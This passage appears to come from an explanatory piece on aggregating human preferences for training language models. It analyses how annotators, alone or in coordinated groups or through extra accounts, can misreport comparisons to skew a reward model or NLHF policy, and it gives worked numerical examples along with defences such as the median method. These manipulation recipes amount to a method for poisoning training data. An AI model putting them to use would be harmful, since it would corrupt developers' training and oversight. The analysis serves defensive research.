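The attack works by misreporting the weight of a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose response x scores 1 on a useful feature and 0 on an irrelevant one, and y scores the reverse. Nine annotators give the useful feature a weight of 1, and the tenth gives it −1. If everyone reports honestly, the useful feature's average weight is 0.8 and x wins. If the tenth annotator falsely reports a weight of 100 for the irrelevant feature, that feature's average weight becomes 10 and y wins. In a vote between x and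 y, the tenth annotator could add only one vote for y, and x would win 9 to 1. NLHF limits each annotator's influence in the same way if its preference model reproduces the vote shares, but it might not if the model predicts votes from weighted features.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, by reducing the problem to voting, that every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. With 100 annotators, that is 1 per cent. Random dictatorship reaches this bound when utilities are non-negative, because each annotator gets their own favourite at least 1/k of the time.

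Their remedy is an approximate one, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, which gives a range of plausible medians.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in that range.

In the example above, the medians are 1 and 0, so x wins despite the lie. The method also assumes that a policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets each average to one end of its range, depending on the sign of the feature's weight. Taking the median amounts to a majority vote on each sign, and because each vote has only two options, nobody gains by voting against their preference.

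Responses rarely allow such independent control, since adding detail, for example, usually adds length. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. With k annotators, d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying scales as √(d/n), times a factor for how well that person's comparisons cover the possible policies. The bound on lost welfare includes a larger term, k√(d/n), also times a coverage factor. For 100 annotators and ten features, n would have to be well above 100,000 to make k√(d/n) small. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer comparisons may be enough in practice.

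### Paid annotators and organized groups

A typical annotator has little to gain from such lies. In the example with 120 people, suppose the liar values their three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0. The lie raises their average utility from 0.583 to 0.593, and in a population a hundred times larger the gain would be about a hundredth as large. Someone paid to label comparisons may never use the model, in which case how the developer pays them matters more than the voting rule. Paying per comparison rewards speed, and paying for agreement with other annotators rewards guessing the majority's view, which would exaggerate the margins. Researchers have designed payments that make honest labels worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical.

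Showing each annotator only a few pairs doesn't prevent manipulation, because the annotator with the ranking b ≻ c ≻ a has to misreport only the comparison between b and c. But it is hard to know when this will help, because if the majorities ran the other way round the cycle, the same lie would make a, their last choice, more likely. An annotator who knows nothing about the other votes has no reason to expect a gain.

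Voters' incentives to answer honestly also depend on when their answers take effect. In the urn process described earlier, each comparison immediately decides the winner of a round, so a voter who cares only about that round should answer honestly. Brandl and Brandt concede that a voter who also cares about later rounds may gain by answering dishonestly to change the urn's contents. Labelling training data resembles this second case, because an annotator's choice affects only what the model does afterwards.

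With a KL penalty, the earlier stability bound limits how much one person can change the policy. If n people judge every pair, one person can change each entry of P by at most 1/n, so the absolute changes in the policy's probabilities add up to at most 1/(nτ). For 10,000 people and τ = 0.008, that is 0.0125. With the same τ and 17 people, roughly the average group in the CoVal dataset, the bound is above 7, which is uninformative because the changes can never add up to more than 2. Real datasets may have only a few judgments per prompt, and one annotator's labels can affect many related prompts through the preference model.

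Organized groups are a greater threat. Hoang proves that any rule that always returns the Condorcet winner lets some group gain by lying together. Suppose 45 of 100 annotators rank y ≻ x ≻ z, 30 rank x ≻ y ≻ z and 25 rank z ≻ x ≻ y. The Condorcet winner is x, which beats y by 55 to 45 and z by 75 to 25. If the 45 supporters of y all report y ≻ z ≻ x, z appears to beat x by 70 to 30 and the majorities form a cycle. The maximal lottery then returns x with probability 0.5, y with 0.4 and z with 0.1. Members of the group prefer y to x and x to z, so they get an outcome better than x four times as often as a worse one.

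A reward model is easier to attack in this case. If only 11 of the 45 lie, y overtakes x in Borda score, and a policy that maximizes the reward always returns y. Under the maximal lottery, at least 31 must lie before the group gains by pairwise comparison. The group can gain more by coordinating carefully. If 24 of the 45 report z ≻ y ≻ x and the other 21 report y ≻ z ≻ x, y's majority over z shrinks to two votes, and the lottery returns y about 77 per cent of the time. The plan is risky because if two more people reported z ≻ y ≻ x, the lottery would always return z, the group's last choice.

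The true preferences in this example are single-peaked, with x in the middle. Hoang proves that groups can't gain in such cases under the version of the rule that uses only the signs of the majorities. That version would return an even mixture, which gives the group something better than x no more often than something worse. NLHF uses the sizes of the majorities, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

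A group may not need to lie if its members can open several accounts. The participation proof also holds when the newcomer is a second account belonging to someone who has already voted, so by pairwise comparison an extra account never hurts its owner. Suppose 51 people prefer y and 49 prefer y′. Three extra accounts for y′ give it a majority of 52 to 51, and the maximal lottery switches from always returning y to always returning y′. Under random dictatorship, the same accounts would raise the probability of y′ only from 49 to about 50.5 per cent. If annotators are anonymous even to the system that collects their labels, the developer can't count people instead of accounts or use the median method, which requires knowing which labels came from the same person.
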